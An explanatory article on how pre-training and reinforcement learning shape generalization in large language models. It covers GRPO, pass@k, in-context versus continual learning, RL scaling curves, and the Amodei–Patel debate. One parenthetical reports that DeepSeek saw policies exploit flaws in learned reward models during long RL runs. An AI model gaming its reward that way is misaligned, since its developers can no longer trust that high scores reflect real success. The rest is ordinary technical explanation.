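# Generalization from pre-training and from reinforcement learning in large language models

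## How the two training stages work and what generalization means

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them, which developers set mainly in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge and varied body of writing. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at tasks, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

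Generalization is success on tasks that the training did not cover. Pre-training and reinforcement learning (RL) both produce some generalization, but researchers disagree about how much each produces, whether RL adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, and whether a model with fixed weights can learn a new task from its prompt. Some of this disagreement arises because people use the same word for different measurements.

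### Pre-training

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary (a common word is usually one token, a rare word several). At each position the model takes in the earlier tokens and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training then compares this forecast with the token that actually came next. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token, averaged over the text:

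$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, T for the number of tokens, x_t for the token at position t and x_{<t} for all the tokens before it. The loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the true token a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the probability was 0.05. After each batch of text, an optimizer computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that increases the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

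This objective doesn't specify any tasks, but a model that has learned some physics will predict the last line of a worked physics solution better than one that has learned none. The same is true of contracts, recipes and computer code. This is the basic reason to expect broad ability from training on an objective that looks so narrow.

Pre-training produces a base model, which is the model before any later training stages. It continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Much of the argument about RL starts from a finding by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt held no worked examples, yet they still produced well-formed, correct solutions to hard problems if sampled enough times.

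### One step of reinforcement learning

In RL, the model receives a prompt, writes a complete attempt and gets a score, with no text to imitate. Researchers call the model in this setting a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible outputs or actions. The policy is written π_θ(y | x), where y is an attempt at a prompt x.

The score can come from a second model that imitates human preferences. Much recent work on reasoning instead uses a verifiable reward, which an automatic check computes. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, compared the final answer of each maths attempt with the known answer, and compiled each competition program and ran it against test cases. (It kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training because it had seen policies exploit their flaws during long runs.)

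The aim is to maximize the average reward, J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) r(y). Only the probabilities in this sum depend on the weights. The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the gradient of the whole sum into an average over the model's own attempts:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

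This is the policy gradient, which Lambert splits into two parts in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online book on post-training. The logarithm term gives the direction in weight space that makes an attempt more likely, and the multiplier in front measures how good the attempt was. A positive multiplier raises the attempt's probability and a negative one lowers it.

On its own, the formula gives noisy updates, and when rewards are 0 or 1, it never directly makes a failed attempt less likely. The usual remedy is to score each attempt by the difference between its reward and the expected reward. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs fewer computing resources. It samples several attempts at the same prompt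 and uses their average reward as the expected reward.

Suppose that the prompt is 17 × 24 and the group has four attempts:

| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Minus group mean (0.25) | Divided by standard deviation (0.43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 308 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The adjusted reward is called the advantage, and it replaces r(y) in the formula. Subtracting the mean removes noise from the update without changing its average direction. For example, suppose a toy policy has a single weight that decides between the right answer and a wrong one, and it starts with a 25% chance of being right. One update from the group above, with the fourth column as the multipliers and a step size of 1, raises that chance to about 28.7%. Three quarters of the change in the weight comes from the one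 success and the rest from the three failures.

In the simplest version of GRPO, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If an attempt reaches a correct answer through a bad step, training reinforces the bad step along with the good ones. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which gave better results but requires a way to judge individual steps.

The full algorithm compares an attempt's new probability with its old one and stops pushing it further once the ratio passes a set limit. The original version also adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, though *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations drop this penalty. The version in *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) skips the division by the standard deviation, because with finely graded rewards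 that division can turn a trivial difference in reward into a large update.

If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change (setting aside any drift penalty). The training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt. A problem that the model solves 2% of the time yields at least one success in about 28% of groups of 16, which is often enough for RL to learn from. If the model solves the problem once in ten thousand attempts, the figure is about 0.2%. RL has to work with attempts that the model already makes occasionally, and this is the starting point for the view that RL only selects from what pre-training supplied.

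Real runs repeat this step thousands of times. DeepSeek-AI trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 512 attempts (16 at each of 32 questions). The model's average success rate on a single attempt at problems from a 2024 US mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

An attempt can also span several steps instead of being one block of text. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), each attempt is an episode of robot control in which a model with 4 billion weights writes code, gets back text and camera images, and writes more code. In each training iteration, the model attempts 16 task instances 8 times each, and the group arithmetic is the same as in the multiplication example.

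### What happens between the two stages

Most developers put supervised fine-tuning (SFT) between pre-training and RL. In SFT, the model trains on written example answers, usually with the same next-token loss as in pre-training. *LoopVL* (2026), on a model that handles images as well as text, gives the typical form of this loss, which is computed only on the tokens of the answer, not those of the question.

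*DeepSeekMath* describes the gradients of both SFT and RL as the direction that makes a token more likely, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from a dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the text comes from the current model, and the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative. An experiment that replaces SFT with RL usually changes both the source of the text and the coefficient, so we can't tell from a difference in generalization alone which change caused it.

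Mid-training comes between pre-training and SFT. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as keeping the next-token objective but moving to a curated blend with more mathematics, code, long documents and question-and-answer text. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024, and its usage still varies. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) distinguishes mid-training, which retains some general text, from "continued pre-training", which in that paper's setup switches entirely to specialized text.

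Liu and colleagues also measured what it buys. They pre-trained models of up to a billion weights on web text, mixed in different specialized data partway through, and then fine-tuned each model on several targets. For the largest model, mixing in code cut the loss on Python code from 2.174 to 1.888, while mixing in mathematics left it at 2.175. On grade-school maths problems the maths mixture cut the loss from 0.942 to 0.851, and the code mixture only to 0.927. The benefit went mostly to the subject in the mixture. (These are prediction losses in small models, so they don't settle what happens to problem-solving in large ones.)

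Pre-training uses far more data than the later stages. The model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) was pre-trained on 7.1 trillion tokens and mid-trained on about 100 billion, followed by SFT, preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers), and RL. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes much the same sequence for another openly documented model, along with a separate experiment that runs RL directly from the base model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also went straight from base model to RL. Its successor, DeepSeek-R1, was first trained on a small set of example answers, then went through RL, more SFT, and RL again.

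*Instella-MoE Technical Report* uses "base model" for the model produced by mid-training and a further stage that lengthens the context. A comparison between "the base model" and "the RL model" may therefore start from a model that has already been trained on a hundred billion tokens of curated science and reasoning text. A reader who assumes the base model has only been pre-trained will credit the wrong stage.

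### Four kinds of transfer

Transfer is a change in performance on tasks of a kind that training did not include. It can be negative. Fresh problems of the same type and difficulty as the training problems don't count; doing well on those shows only that the model hasn't memorized answers. Beyond that, "it generalizes" can mean at least four things:

| Transfer to | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
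|---|---|---|---|
| Harder problems | The number of steps, or the difficulty | Subject and setting | Train on problems with up to 10 operations, test on 15 to 20 |
| New wording of the same structure | The story and its vocabulary | The calculation underneath | Train on animals in a zoo, test on teachers in a school |
| New subjects | The knowledge and methods required | The format of question and answer | Train on mathematics, test on programming |
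| New environments | What the model observes and which actions it can take | The job of carrying out an instruction over several turns | Train in a web shop, test in a simulated household |

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built a test bed that varies the difficulty of a problem separately from its wording. Each problem starts as a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose links are the dependencies between them. The number of links sets the difficulty. A template then turns the graph into a story, so the same graph can become a zoo problem or a school problem. They trained their base model only on such problems, so they knew what it had and hadn't seen. This control makes the setup less realistic, because the models have only 100 million weights and do only synthetic arithmetic.

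With ordinary models, nobody outside the developer knows what the pre-training text contained, so a task that seems new may have appeared in it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues already had this worry in 2021. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, they wrote 164 programming problems by hand because the public code they had trained on contained solutions to many published problems.

*DeepSeekMath* tests transfer from code to maths by comparing two models with 1.3 billion weights, one trained on 400 billion tokens of code and the other on 400 billion tokens of general text. The code-trained model solved 5.9% of a set of grade-school maths problems, and the other solved 2.9%. When the models could write Python to reach the answer, the scores were 12.4% and 3.3%. The scores without Python are better evidence of transfer, because the code-trained model had already practised writing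 Python, but they differ by only 3 percentage points.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that act over many turns, and measured transfer to harder problems separately from transfer to new environments. They divided the tasks in each of five environments into easy and hard ones, based on how well a 7-billion-weight model did on them before RL. After RL on only the easy tasks of a simulated web shop, that model's score on the shop's hard tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The easy and hard tasks shared the same pages and possible actions, so this gain doesn't show transfer to a new environment. To test that, they trained models with RL in one environment and ran them in the other four, which were held out of training.

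The categories overlap. A new environment often requires new knowledge, and a problem in an unfamiliar subject may also be harder. When a test changes two things at once, either change could cause a failure.

### Measuring success with one attempt and with many

Language models sample their outputs, so the same model may solve a problem on one try and miss it on the next. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is pass@1. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

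$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model has a p = 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt (pass@1), its chance of solving it at least once is 28% in 16 attempts (pass@16), 73% in 64 (pass@64) and 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%, in 128 (pass@128).

Researchers don't know p and have to estimate it. Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones and computed the chance that a random selection of k of them would include a success:

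$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Putting the observed rate c/n into the simpler formula gives a biased estimate. With 4 successes in 200 attempts, it gives a pass@100 of 87%, while the unbiased estimate is 94%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the estimate also depends on the attempts being independent draws from the same model on the same prompt.

A model can solve many more problems when it gets repeated attempts. In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of their test problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

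Because pass@1 and pass@k measure different things, they can rank two models in opposite orders. Take two problems, and a base model before and after RL (the numbers are invented):

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance per attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Problem B, chance per attempt | 5% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 12.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@64 | 98% | 53% |

After RL, the model solves A far more often but almost never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores much higher than the base model. With 64 attempts, the base model solves both problems almost every time, while the trained model usually solves only A. Yue and colleagues report this kind of reversal between real base models and their RL-trained versions.

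The trained model may still be able to solve B. With a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, it would solve B at least once in 4,096 tries 98% of the time. No single value of k can distinguish problems the model never solves from those it rarely solves, and the choice of k partly determines the result.

At high values of k, a model can also solve problems by luck. With hundreds of attempts at a maths problem, some will reach the right number through wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked this by hand on the hardest grade-school problems that their base model had solved, and found that for 24 of 25, at least one attempt had valid reasoning. Programs that must pass a set of tests are much harder to get right by accident. Sampling settings also affect the results. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a low "temperature" (less random output) was best for pass@1 and a high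 one for pass@100, so a comparison at a single setting can favour either low or high k.

Pass@k also assumes that there is a way to recognize the correct attempt. Given 100 attempts per problem, a further-trained version of Codex produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, without running the tests, 44.5% were correct, which is closer to what users get if they have no way to check the programs.

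RL also has the most room to improve a model on problems where pass@k is much higher than pass@1. Zhang and colleagues call these problems, which the model usually fails but sometimes solves over many attempts, the model's edge of competence. The 2% problem is an example.

### Learning in the context window and learning in the weights

A model can also improve without any change to its weights, by using examples or experience in its context window. This is called in-context learning. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time, including its instructions and its own earlier steps. For example, many models do better on an unfamiliar type of puzzle when the prompt includes three solved ones. The most common explanation is that this ability comes from pre-training, and RL on long tasks may strengthen it. Models differ in how much they benefit. In *DeepSeekMath*,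 GPT-4 improved when the prompt included worked examples, while the paper's own 7-billion-weight model scored about the same with and without them. The effect is strong enough that Yue and colleagues left such examples out of their base-model prompts to avoid confounding the comparison with RL.

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after deployment. In the strict sense, the experience must change the model's weights; in the loose sense, any lasting improvement counts, including notes that the system saves and reads later. For example, a coding assistant might discover that a company's test suite runs only with an obscure setting. If it remembers this for the rest of the session, that is in-context learning. If it saves the setting to a file and loads the file the next morning, it has learned continually in the loose sense. It has learned continually in the strict sense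 only if its developer trains it further on the episode, so that it knows the setting with an empty context window. People can therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether today's models can learn on the job, because they are using the term in different senses.

In strict continual learning, new updates can damage old abilities, a risk that the loose kind largely avoids. Researchers call this damage forgetting and measure it by testing the model again on earlier material. Liu and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had raised a model's loss on ordinary web text. Xi and colleagues ran RL in one environment after another, retested each model on the earlier environments, and found little forgetting. Both experiments took place during development, on tasks the researchers had chosen, so at best they approximate the conditions of a model that updates itself on whatever its users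 bring.

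## The view that broad training in both stages is enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks developers may already have the methods they need. In Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that pre-training and RL both generalize because the training covers enough different things. He also claimed that the resulting skill, combined with learning inside the context window, may do most of what on-the-job learning does for people.

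### From narrow data to broad data

The argument goes back to "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document Amodei wrote in 2017. He argued that clever new techniques matter little and that progress depends on about seven things: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as everything else grows, and two conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable. Predicting text is one such objective, and reaching a goal for reward is another. Amodei therefore calls it "a red herring" to treat RL as different from pre-training on this point.

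He points to the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, as a precedent. As he remembers it, GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of mostly literary text, and getting better at that text did little to improve it on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and it began to generalize. He recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, which amounts to a crude linear regression on numbers it had never seen.

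Amodei thinks RL is following the same path, some years behind. Developers started with maths contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other kinds of task. Patel asked why companies build environments to teach a model to use Slack if the model can learn such things during use. Amodei answered that Anthropic wants enough variety in its environments for the model to generalize. It isn't trying to cover every skill, just as nobody chooses pre-training text to cover every possible sentence.

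This argument rests on one precedent, which may not carry over to RL. The web already held text on almost every subject, so OpenAI only had to collect it. With RL, someone has to build each environment and a way to score attempts, and even a thousand environments could closely resemble one another. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean collecting more attempts in one environment, adding tasks under the same rules, or building new worlds with different rules. The paper favours new worlds, arguing that agents trained in a few fixed environments often collapse when the rules change. Building new worlds is also the closest match to the move from fiction to the web.

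The direct tests are small, but they tend to support Amodei's view. In *RLVE* (2025), adding training environments improved the performance of all four tested models on 50 held-out environments, while more data from the same environments was not enough. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports better results on outside maths tests after RL on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments than after RL on 25,000 real programming problems. That comparison changes the source of the problems as well as the number of environments, so breadth may not explain the whole difference. Training can also remain narrow in other ways when the environments vary. According to *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such work often uses a single harness, the software through which the model acts.

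### How performance grows with more RL

Amodei's other ground for optimism is that performance keeps rising as RL training gets longer. He said that other companies had reported log-linear gains on maths contests, and that Anthropic sees the same on a wide variety of RL tasks. Log-linear means that every tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points:

$$R(C) = R_0 + b\,\log_{10}(C/C_0)$$

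Here R is the success rate, C is the computing power spent on RL, R_0 is the success rate at a starting amount C_0, and b is the gain per tenfold increase in C.

Meta reported this shape for one of its models in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Pass@1 and pass@16 on the training tasks both rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps, and accuracy on held-out tasks rose smoothly. Meta doesn't state how much the held-out tasks differed from the training tasks, so the gains on them could reflect anything from solving new problems of a familiar type to transfer to unfamiliar types of task.

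*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, uses OpenAI's published data on its reasoning models to work out how much compute log-linear returns require. From the charts for o1 and o3 on AIME, a US maths contest, Ord estimated that scores rose from about 33% to 66% with a hundredfold increase in RL compute, and from about 26% to 88% with a ten-thousandfold increase. Both are roughly 16 points per tenfold increase, which fits the log-linear claim well. But developers could increase RL compute this much only because they had started from a very low base, and Ord expects further increases of this size to become impractical soon.

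Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* gives rough estimates of the slowdown. RL compute can grow tenfold every few months only until RL runs are as large as the biggest training runs of any kind. After that, it has to grow with total training compute, which increases about fourfold a year. A tenfold increase then takes around 20 months and would add 16 points on a test like AIME if methods didn't improve.

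A success rate can't follow a straight line for ever, because it can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, R_0 is now the success rate at the bottom of the curve, and B sets the steepness. The middle of such a curve is easy to mistake for a straight line. Take an invented model with R_0 = 20%, A = 60% and B = 1:

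| RL compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Success rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.6% | |
| 1 | 40.0% | 16.4 points |
| 10 | 56.4% | 16.4 points |
| 100 | 59.6% | 3.2 points |

A developer who measured only the first three rows would see perfect log-linear growth and forecast 73% for the fourth.

Khatri's team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for their experiments. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the success rate at 100,000. With their best recipe, the success rate levelled off at a ceiling of 61% on problems from the same collection as the training problems, well below a perfect score. One change to numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a larger model needed only a sixth of the RL compute to beat a smaller model's final score. These results mostly fit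 the view of Amodei, who lists both scale and numerical stability among his ingredients. But the choice of loss function also raised the ceiling, and that looks more like the cleverness he discounts.

These curves measure how much a model improves on the kind of problem it trains on. Khatri and colleagues don't settle whether these gains carry over to other kinds of problems, but they report a reason for caution. Runs that used small batches of problems stopped improving on outside benchmarks while still improving on problems held back from the training set.

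Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts outside the training subject. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-weight model on maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Over the first 200 steps, a straight line and an S-curve fitted almost equally well. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the maths-only model stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed model levelled off and the line increasingly overestimated its scores. Forecasts held up well for maths but poorly for coding and planning. This shows that a smooth curve in one subject is a poor guide to others. It is not evidence against breadth, because 5,000 extra problems in one more subject fall far short of the variety Amodei has in mind.

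The idea that the two stages work together has better support. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small models on records of human chess games and then ran RL on chess puzzles. Within the range they tested, gains were roughly log-linear, and models with more pre-training gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. A language model with a billion weights showed the same pattern in maths. Except in their smallest chess models, though, pass@16 hardly changed during RL. Meta's pass@16 did rise, but Meta measured it on the training tasks, while Shen and colleagues used separate puzzles.

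### Trained skill plus context in place of learning on the job

Amodei admits that the amount of data this training takes is a puzzle. Models train on trillions of tokens in pre-training, far more than a person encounters in a lifetime. His tentative answer is that evolution has already shaped the human brain, whereas a model starts from random weights. He therefore places pre-training and RL somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does in life, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

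If that is right, a fair comparison with a new employee should start after training and measure how much the model can learn from its context window. Amodei describes in-context learning as like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He equates a million tokens with days of human learning, and notes that he would need days or weeks to read a million words. (At 250 words a minute, it would take about 67 hours.) The comparison with evolution makes it plausible that a slow training process could produce a quick learner, but experiments are needed to show how quick.

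Amodei's main example is software. A new programmer may need six months to get to know a company's codebase, while a coding agent can read it into the context and start work. Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the codebase isn't among the main complaints he sees about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Patel suggested that code is a special case because the codebase acts as a written memory. Amodei replied that this concedes his point, because if reading the code gives the model everything a person would have learned over those months, then the context window has replaced on-the-job learning.

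That reply works for written knowledge, but it leaves out whatever the code doesn't record, such as why the team abandoned an earlier design or which customer complains when a feature breaks.

Patel's own test case was a video editor, who spends months learning Patel's tastes and those of his audience. No single file contains this knowledge, but Amodei expects a future model to gather it by using a computer as a person would, looking up earlier interviews, going through the history of edits and asking Patel and his staff questions. The claim therefore depends on computer use, which Amodei named as one of the things still blocking deployment.

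It may also require a much larger context window. If a million tokens cover one or two weeks of work, six months would take 13 to 26 million. Amodei calls longer contexts an engineering problem. Developers have to train models at the longer length and fit the intermediate results stored for every token into the chips' memory. He attributes the loss of quality that users notice in long contexts to training on shorter ones.

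He doesn't much mind which mechanism lets a model handle something new. When asked about robots, he said a model might handle an unfamiliar robot because it had trained in many simulated environments, because it learned within its context, or because somebody had solved continual learning.

### What Amodei reports from inside Anthropic, and how sure he is

Much valuable work can't be checked automatically. Amodei's examples are planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR and writing a novel. If RL on verifiable rewards improved only tasks with such rewards, his argument would fail for all of these. He told Patel that "substantial generalization" from verifiable to unverifiable tasks is already happening, but he named no tasks and gave no figures.

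Good grades on a released model's essays or plans wouldn't show where the skill came from. Developers also train on subjective rewards such as human preferences, which Amodei counts as part of RL, so a model may write better because its training rewarded good writing. A clean test would compare essays or plans from the same model before and after RL on verifiable tasks alone, using judges who don't know which version wrote them. Independent researchers can run this test on openly released models, but they would need Anthropic's cooperation to run it on Claude. They would also need that cooperation to check the log-linear gains Amodei reports across many tasks, for which he cited no published curve.

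Amodei gives a 90% chance that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years. About half of his remaining doubt is about outside shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips, and the rest is about tasks whose results can't be verified. He can imagine a partial failure in which models master every task that can be checked and many that can't, but not all of them. He also has a hunch, which he puts at about 50/50, that it will take only one to three years.

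He is more guarded about whether broad training and context will be enough on their own. He said the two together "may just be enough", but that he doesn't know for sure and there may be gaps. He expects them to cover a large fraction of the distance, and to generate trillions of dollars in revenue even if something is missing.

Anthropic is also working on continual learning, and Amodei sees a good chance of a solution within a year or two. But one method he has in mind is a longer context, which could count as continual learning only in the loose sense. Its success would depend on the same in-context learning that he already expects to provide most of what is needed.

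## The view that models must keep learning after deployment

The interviewer disagrees with Amodei. Two months before they spoke, Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that a model that learned as people do wouldn't need special training on each piece of office software. He went further in two essays from June 2026. He thinks models can pick up many valuable skills only by doing real work, and that what they learn there has to reach their weights, which is continual learning in the strict sense.

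### An environment for every office program

Developers pay other companies to build environments in which a model practises browsing the web or building financial models in Excel. People don't rehearse every program they might need before they start work. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this practice is pointless, and if they won't, AI that can do most office jobs is still some way off.

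Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation in which a biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was textbook image classification and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel doesn't dispute this, but he argues that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job includes many other small judgments that change from day to day. A separate training run for each would cost more than it saved, while a person can learn them from a few comments.

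One reply is that it's more efficient to teach a common skill once than to have the model relearn it for every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals, but says people underestimate how many skills are specific to one company. His concession weakens the Excel example, since spreadsheets are nearly as common as browsers.

The number of environments doesn't distinguish Patel's view from Amodei's either, because Amodei also wants a great many, for variety. A better test would measure how much practice a model needs to learn each new program. Researchers could train models in 10, 100 and 1,000 environments without spreadsheets, then count the attempts each model needs to master a spreadsheet program. The count should fall sharply as variety grows if Amodei is right, and stay high if Patel is right.

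Hiring by data companies is slightly better evidence. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel points to job listings for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers who write realistic securities filings. He says each skill takes hundreds of experts. If practice at one kind of document carried over well to the next, developers would have less reason to buy such specialized data. Still, the listings don't show how a model would do without this data, and a company may pay a lot to make an already good model slightly more reliable.

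### Tasks that training can repeat

Patel says in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that models have improved more slowly at using a computer than at coding and maths. Software can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item or submitted a tax return, so Patel concludes that a verifiable reward isn't enough for fast progress. A task also has to be "grindable", meaning that developers can reset it and run it many times in parallel.

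Coding passes this test. A developer can copy a software project with a missing feature a thousand times and set an agent to work on each copy. Nobody can send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because the company would detect the bots and block them. Developers can build imitations of Slack, Gmail and other applications instead, but this takes a lot of labour. Patel expects models to write good imitations themselves before long, so he doesn't think computer use will stay hard. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had made a similar point in November 2025, saying that an environment must be resettable and efficient as well as rewardable (quoted in Willison, 2025).

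GRPO needs repeated attempts at the same task because it compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. With only one attempt in a group, the average equals that attempt's own reward, so the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. To train a model to run a shop using GRPO with groups of 16, a developer would need 16 copies of the same town, with the same customers and rivals, and would have to wait years for the scores. Shops in 16 different real towns wouldn't work, because a good location could make up for bad decisions. The market would also have changed by the next round. Patel makes the same argument about winning court cases, trading in the markets and helping a candidate win an election.

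This arithmetic supports him better than the computer-use example does. He lists other reasons for slow progress there, including the shortage of good image and video data in pre-training. Progress may not even have been slow. Amodei recalled in his interview with Patel that scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months. (A benchmark has to be repeatable, so the rise is also what Patel's argument predicts.)

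But the need for a group of identical attempts comes from one family of algorithms, and RL has others. Richard Sutton, who invented many of the field's main techniques and won the 2024 Turing Award, described one to Patel in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025. Patel had asked how an agent could learn from a start-up that might pay off only after ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, in which the agent keeps a running forecast of its eventual success and learns from changes in the forecast:

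$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

V is the forecast, s and s′ are the situations before and after an action, and r is any reward received in between. If signing a large customer raises the forecast from 0.10 to 0.15, the agent gets a signal of +0.05 at once, without waiting ten years or running a second copy of the company. But the agent needs a good forecast, which is hard to learn in a field with few recorded outcomes.

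The breadth view holds that skills from repeatable tasks will carry over to unrepeatable ones, so it also doesn't require anyone to train on elections. Patel calls this transfer an open empirical question. He asks whether a model with endless RL training could have given Lyndon Johnson better advice in his 1948 Senate race than Johnson's own judgment, or built SpaceX from $100 million in 2002. The repeatability argument therefore counts against Amodei's position only if this transfer is weak.

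### From short tasks to long ones

Patel takes a remark by Amodei as a hint that RL on short tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to long ones. In February, while explaining why models get worse in long contexts, Amodei said that "maybe you get these degradations" if you train at a small context length and serve the model at a long one. If RL on short tasks doesn't carry over, Patel asks, how could an agent trained on office work build a business from scratch?

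Patel concedes that he may be reading too much into Amodei's remark, and the remark gives him little support. Amodei hedged it and called the problem one of engineering. He was also talking about the number of tokens in the context, which is different from the length of a task. An agent that reads a million tokens of code to answer one question has a long context but a short task. An agent that runs a shop for a year from a file of notes could be doing a long task with a short context.

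The remark does support the narrower point that competence at one length doesn't guarantee competence at another. Amodei's remedy is to train at the longer length, which developers can do with text but not with a business that takes ten years. To test Patel's inference directly, researchers would keep the context length fixed, train a model on ten-step tasks and test it on hundred-step tasks.

### The comparison with people

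Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, makes the broader claim that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He told Patel this in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview. His example was a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He suspects that developers take inspiration for RL environments from the tests they want to do well on, which would explain why models score well but disappoint in use.

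Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models resemble the first. But when Patel asked what the second student had, Sutskever could only call it the "it" factor. Amodei could accept the entire comparison and recommend more varied practice.

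Sutskever's argument about evolution is harder to answer. Amodei suggests that evolution did for people some of what pre-training does for models. Sutskever finds this plausible for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years, but not for maths and coding, which are recent. He concludes that people may have a better way of learning. He said he has ideas about what this is but couldn't discuss them. Recent skills may still draw on old ones, such as planning and spatial reasoning, so the argument doesn't rule out help from evolution.

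Patel estimates that a person, at about 2,000 words an hour, takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, or between 50,000 and a million times as many. *AI Learning Efficiency* uses a deliberately excessive rate for people of 100 words a minute, 12 hours a day, which gives only 105 million words by the age of four. Even if that rate continued to 18, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have trained on about 20,000 times as much data.

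Some argue that evolution supplied the missing data, but Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store terabytes of model weights. Evolution more likely supplied good settings and objectives for learning. Others argue that the missing data comes from everything people see and hear. Patel notes that blind and deaf people lack much of this data and have the same general intelligence. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes the same observation.

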